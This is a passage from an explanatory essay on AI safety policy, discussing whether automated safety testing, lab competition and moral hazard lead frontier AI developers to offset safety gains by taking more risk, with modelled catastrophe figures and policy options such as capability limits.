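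OpenAI cited automation to defend the shorter schedule, but that doesn't prove automation was the cause. Internal records could help identify the cause. If managers set the shorter deadlines before the automated tests were ready, competition is the more likely cause. If they shortened the deadlines only after seeing good results from the tests, efficiency or risk compensation is more likely. To tell efficiency from risk compensation, someone could run the old and new procedures on the same model and compare the faults they find. If the new procedure misses more faults and the company releases the model anyway, it has accepted more risk, whether or not it realises this.

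Developers' conduct in 2026 does not settle the matter. Anthropic's pause on releases shows that a leading company will sometimes wait for better safeguards. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that several leading developers had adopted voluntarily.

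### When to expect an offset

Risk compensation is more likely when the people taking the risk can see that safety has improved. Trammell therefore favours safety work that people believe to be less effective than it is, but he admits that a lab can hardly use a new method without knowing about it. A regulator could more easily avoid overstating what its tests show. If an automated test covers only three of the five known ways to misuse a model, the regulator should say so prominently when it publishes the result. Tests can also make developers more careful by showing that a model is more dangerous than they thought.

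Competition makes companies more likely to offset a safety gain by taking more risk, because doing so may help them overtake their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and tended to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. The experiment didn't test how they would respond to a new safety measure. Some kinds of competition may improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products with another company's AI and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. Competition between the companies building these products generally led to more investment in safety, but the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

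For catastrophic risks, Gan's model suggests that more safety work is a poor substitute for a limit on speed. In its illustrative scenario, three labs race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research, set to serve the labs' joint interests, stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 per cent. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, but they show how much a race can reduce the benefit of safety work. Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the White House accord, because each still gains as much from speeding up. Trammell likewise suggests policies that both improve safety and cap capability.

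The danger is greater when someone other than the decision-maker will suffer the harm. Economists call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from risk compensation, which begins when an action becomes less likely to cause harm, but the two can reinforce each other. In Gan's model, a lab gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe, and the model leaves out losses to everyone outside the labs. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would give them a reason to keep more of any safety gain, although no company could pay for the worst catastrophes. Officials can have similar incentives. An official who approves a model a month early may get the credit immediately, and may have left the agency by the time anyone discovers a mistake.
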